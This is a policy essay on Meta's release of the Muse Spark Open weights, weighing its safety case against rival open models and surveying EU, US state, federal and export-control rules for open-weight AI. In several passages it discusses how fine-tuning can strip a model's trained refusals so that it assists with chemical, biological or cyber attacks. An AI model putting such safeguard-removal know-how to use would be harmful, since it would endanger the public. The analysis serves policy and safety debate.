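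A new framework could have changed the threshold for release, for example by counting only the risk that a release adds to existing open models. The new name alone doesn't show that it did. If the April rules still applied in substance, Meta must have concluded either that version 1.2 could not substantially contribute to an attack even without its refusals, or that the refusals were adequate for an open release. The first conclusion would conflict with the April results unless something about the model had changed, and the second would conflict with most of the evidence on fine-tuning.

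Open-weight rivals grew stronger between April and October, when Moonshot published Kimi K3 and Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Muse Spark Open seems roughly level with them in general ability. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* reports that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 all scored higher than Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming test. But Muse Spark Open beat Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on agentic tasks and visual reasoning in Meta's own benchmarks, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026).

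The best argument for the release is that it adds little risk beyond what these rivals already pose, although this argument isn't in the announcement. It probably holds for cyberattacks, where the original Muse Spark was well behind and Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws. It is weaker for chemistry, where Muse Spark led the best open model by more than 13 points in April.

If rivals were the real reason, Meta used a baseline that its April rules mostly exclude. Meta would also need to explain why it didn't publish in April, when the unnamed model A already matched or beat Muse Spark on two of the three bottleneck tests. Zuckerberg argues that the United States needs competitive open models, so rivals plausibly influenced the decision, but his argument doesn't show that they changed the safety assessment.

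Wang's explanation in October suggests a simpler policy of keeping only the most advanced models closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Wang gave security and performance as reasons for keeping those models closed. Muse Spark was Meta's most advanced model in April but no longer was by 15 October, because Meta had launched Muse Wonder two days earlier. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the* reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 points on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, two behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

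A policy of publishing a model's weights once it is no longer the best gives defenders time and keeps the newest abilities behind safeguards, but it doesn't set a safety threshold. If Meta published every flagship's weights six months after launch, Muse Wonder's would come out in April 2027 no matter how much the model could help someone make a weapon.

### Evidence that is still needed

In its announcement, Meta doesn't mention testing a maliciously fine-tuned copy of the model. Whether it ran such a test is the most important thing to check in the model card and the full report. A useful account would include the attacker's assumed budget, the training data and the scores before and after training, some of which OpenAI reported for gpt-oss. If Meta ran no such test, its claim to have met the thresholds would apply mainly to people who use the model as published.

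The model's size offers limited protection. Running it at home takes about a terabyte of memory, and Engadget puts the price of four suitable Mac Studio computers at roughly $38,000. That would deter a teenager but not the group with a seven-figure budget in OpenAI's study. Attackers can also rent access from companies that host the model, although those companies could monitor them. Meta's licence restricts some commercial use, but that would do little to deter a terrorist.

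Outside criticism of the October release has been fairly general. The Indian Express editorial, for example, warns that released weights can't be recalled or monitored, which is true of every open release and doesn't show that this one was a mistake. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI seems to have published a test of Muse Spark Open like the one they ran on Kimi K3. Irregular's earlier tests covered the closed Muse Spark, so they don't show what a retrained version 1.2 can do.

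Outsiders have the weights, so they can test how much risk the release added without waiting for Meta. A qualified laboratory could remove the refusals from Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, give all three the same further training in biology and chemistry, and compare the results under secure conditions. If Muse Spark Open did no better than the others, the release probably added little risk, and Meta's decision would look reasonable even though its published explanation was incomplete. If it did much better, especially in chemistry, Meta would have given attackers something new and could only hold back the next version.

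## Rules that could stop or shape a release

Meta didn't need anyone else's approval to publish Muse Spark Open. Before a release, a government can require tests, set conditions or forbid publication. Afterwards it can't recall the copies, so it has to regulate the companies and materials that an attacker still needs.

### Europe's exemption and its limit

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers from preparing most of the technical documents it otherwise requires if they publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. These developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data. A licence that restricts commercial use, as Muse Spark Open's does, probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption.

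The exemption does not apply to a model that poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, even if it plans to publish the weights.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories commit to safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and that suit the way they plan to release the model. That standard would be hard to meet with trained refusals in an open model. The code is more lenient about theft, since its security commitments don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. Meta declined to sign the code, but companies that don't sign must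 still comply with the Act.

The European Commission's enforcement powers, which were due to begin in August 2026, include ordering a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could end public access to a hosted service within a day. If the model's weights had already been released, the order could stop official downloads and future versions, but it couldn't stop people from using existing copies. This limit supports the view in *Beyond the Binary* that current governance frameworks are unequipped for the risks of open weights.

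### State laws treat publication as deployment

California's law on frontier developers (text on Counsel Stack) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for uses that include modification, which clearly covers publishing weights. A large developer has to publish its safety framework and, by the time it deploys a new model, a report on that model. A model card can serve as the report, so Meta's promise to publish a fuller evaluation "soon" doesn't by itself suggest a breach. Under this law, the state can fine a developer that breaks these rules but can't veto a release.

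California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that people could get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This is close to the no-AI baseline, so a developer can't avoid the definition by showing that a rival's open model provides similar information.

New York and Illinois have frontier laws too, but Congress may replace all three state laws. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would federalise them, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

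### The advice of 2024 and what followed

In 2024 the NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* advised the US government against restricting open weights on the evidence then available. The report drew partly on the marginal-risk framework of Kapoor and colleagues. It proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act if warning signs, which it calls "leading indicators", appeared. One indicator is the ability of the best closed models, because open models were likely to match them within months or years.

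Estimates of that gap varied even then. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told the agency that open models were about a year and a half behind. Stability AI gave examples of eight and ten months. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that CAISI's 2026 evaluations put leading Chinese open models roughly six to eight months behind. The gap has narrowed a lot compared with the Center's estimate, but only a little compared with Stability AI's examples.

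The abilities of closed models have changed much more. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed in summer 2025 that their models frequently exceeded human experts in biological expertise. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks. The NTIA's indicator suggests that open-weight models will reach similar abilities during 2027 if they stay less than a year behind closed models.

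CAISI's tests are the kind of evidence the NTIA wanted, but the government has not responded with restrictions. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that the choice between open and closed release was fundamentally up to the developer, and promised a supportive environment for open models. The NTIA had left the government free to act later, but an indicator can trigger action only if someone has decided what level is too high.

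In June 2026, President Trump asked leading developers to submit their most capable models for voluntary cybersecurity tests. Agencies would have up to 30 days before each release, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. Two months later, the White House exempted open models from its vetting plan, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the plan covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, though open models might face review later if their abilities leap forward.

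A reasonable argument for this order is that closed models usually reach a dangerous ability first, so testing them gives the government several months' warning. But a test of a closed model doesn't show what an attacker could make from a different model's weights. If officials discover a leap in ability only after the weights are published, they can do little about it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce risks to acceptable levels.

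### Proposals in Congress

The late-2026 proposals aimed specifically at open weights mostly promote American models and discourage Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would encourage the use of US open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The chairs also want American developers of open models to get more computing power. Neither proposal would stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model.

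Broader safety bills could stop or shape a release. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party in commerce, which would cover a download. According to the office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a catastrophic risk includes a material contribution to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, through help with a weapon, if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". A developer might argue that an existing open model makes the same help publicly available. If courts agreed, each release would expand what counts as publicly available when the next one is judged. California's wording avoids this problem.

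The bill includes emergency restrictions for imminent catastrophic risk. That standard is awkward for open weights because harm could be likely on the day of publication but not imminent. The danger may appear months later, when somebody fine-tunes the model or builds better tools for it.

Other proposals would also let the government intervene:

- Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block models.
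- The SAFE AI Act would combine mandatory safety frameworks with emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could adopt stronger rules.
- Anthropic's draft bill would allow a block only for a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.
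- A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports.

Any of these powers would have to take effect before open weights are published. A court hearing that takes a week can stop a hosted service that is causing harm, but it is far too slow once thousands of people have a copy of the weights. A developer would therefore have to give the government notice and test results before release. A 2025 bill comes closest to this. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would prohibit deployment, explicitly including open-source release, unless the developer was complying with a federal evaluation programme.

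None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Democrats will control both chambers from January, when sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill.

### What export controls can reach

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders. They generally don't cover technology that is already public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that controlled certain closed weights but excluded published ones. A company could therefore need a licence to send a model's weights to a foreign customer but not to publish them.

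*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once weights are public, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. An export licence makes a particular supplier responsible for a particular transfer. When someone copies the weights from a stranger's computer, the developer takes no part in the transfer and can't refuse it.

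The June 2026 order to Anthropic shows that a government can stop and restore access to a model while its developer still hosts it. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States, who were covered under a "deemed export" rule. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* describes the order as a private letter, sent only days after Fable's launch. Khawam says that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions.

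A government could extend export controls to weights that a company is about to publish. An essay in Just Security objects that developers would then have to check who their users were, which would destroy the core of open access. The controls would also do little about domestic misuse, which is a strong objection if the aim is to stop terrorists, since some of them live in the country where the model is made.

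China may restrict its own open models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the thresholds for large models include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten. The proposal would control the weights but still let foreigners use certain AI services through apps and APIs, which is almost the reverse of what the US did in June.

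Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies while the government considers the draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says this requirement covers licensing a technology abroad, among other transfers, but that it is less clear what counts as exporting a model. An open licence arguably licenses the model to the whole world. The interim system hasn't ended Chinese releases. Tencent published Hy4's weights five weeks after it began, but the model has 770 billion parameters, well below the proposed limit, so its release doesn't show how Beijing will treat the largest models.

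### Leverage after a download

The largest open models are hard to run at home, so many attackers would probably rent access from a cloud company. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that policymakers overrate chip restrictions and should pay more attention to cloud services, APIs, identity systems and monitoring. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) similarly argues that the firms providing access are often best placed to act.

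How much checks by cloud services would help depends on how many attackers can avoid those services. Suppose 100 people a year would misuse a model, 80 through a cloud service and 20 on their own machines. If checks stop half of the 80, 60 attackers remain. But if half of the 40 who were stopped then buy their own hardware, 80 attackers remain, and the reduction falls from 40 to 20 per cent. Switching is easier with smaller models.

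A law could also require hosting sites to remove versions of a model that someone has trained to stop refusing harmful requests. This would mainly hinder casual users, and the law wouldn't bind sites in other countries.

Chip controls mainly affect who can build the next model. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through overseas data centres. The rule could slow future Chinese releases, but it does not affect GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, which people have already downloaded.

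Screening DNA orders still works after a model's weights are released, and the AI Action Plan both supported open models and called for federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen. Cyberattacks don't require a comparable material that can be controlled, so after a release the government depends more on cloud companies and on defenders who patch software quickly.

### Mandatory thresholds or company rules

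Supporters of a mandatory threshold first point to the companies' conflict of interest. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, says that "no industry gets to police itself". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei proposed independent safety tests, mandatory thresholds and government authority to block models that officials consider unsafe. Companies can rewrite voluntary rules that become inconvenient. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, and Meta named a different one when it published Muse Spark Open. A law would also let a cautious developer wait without fearing that a domestic rival would publish first.

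The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a release. The signatories of the July letter on open weights also opposed premature restrictions. Voluntary measures have the advantage that developers can change a poor test within weeks, whereas Congress might take years.

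#### Borders

A second essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would send users to Chinese models without slowing China's progress. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* also warns that broad controls could move work to other jurisdictions. Both objections, like the argument from rivals, are much weaker when an American model is well ahead of every open one.

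The claim that the United States can't regulate at home because China won't is a fallacy, according to an essay in Lawfare. Beijing's October proposal gives the essay's argument some support, although China seems to be protecting technology as well as limiting danger. A national law can bind the companies most likely to publish something new, even though it can't bind every developer.

#### Small developers

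Most proposals spare small companies by setting financial or technical limits:

| Rule or proposal | What it covers |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
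| Anthropic's framework | Developers of very large models with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research |

Only companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* warns that a shortage of organisations able to do this work could have the same effect as a ban. It acknowledges that the top tier is far above a start-up's size, so the immediate burden would fall on companies that can afford it.

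Under those limits, a company with $4 billion in revenue and $12 billion in spending would avoid continuing assessment, even though it could publish a model as dangerous as a larger rival's. Exempting small developers from paperwork is reasonable, but there is less reason to exempt them from a worst-case test when their model would be better at biology or hacking than any other open model, since the harm doesn't depend on who published it.

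Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade instead of a general duty. Companies would get protection from antitrust law so they could cooperate on security, and in return would release open models on a predictable schedule after independent risk evaluations. Evaluators would need to be free to delay a scheduled release. Otherwise the schedule would create the same pressure as Z.ai's promise to publish GLM-5.3 within two weeks.

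#### Measurements in law

None of the limits in the table measures how much a modified copy would help an attacker. Training compute is easier to verify, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as methods improve. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. A fixed limit of 10²⁶ would then miss that model, and it would already miss small biological design models.

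The 2025 bill would make such errors hard to correct. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models the bill covers, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would instead let the head of a new department adjust the limit every year.

Congress could avoid much of this problem by putting the duty in the statute and leaving the measurements to an agency. The law would require a developer to test the most dangerous version of its model that an attacker could plausibly make, send the results to the government, and wait a fixed period before releasing the weights. The agency would choose the tests and the scores that block a release, and would have to revise them every year. The 30 days in the June order would be enough to review a developer's results, though probably not to repeat its most expensive training.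 The agency could still set a bad threshold, but it could correct it before the next model came out.
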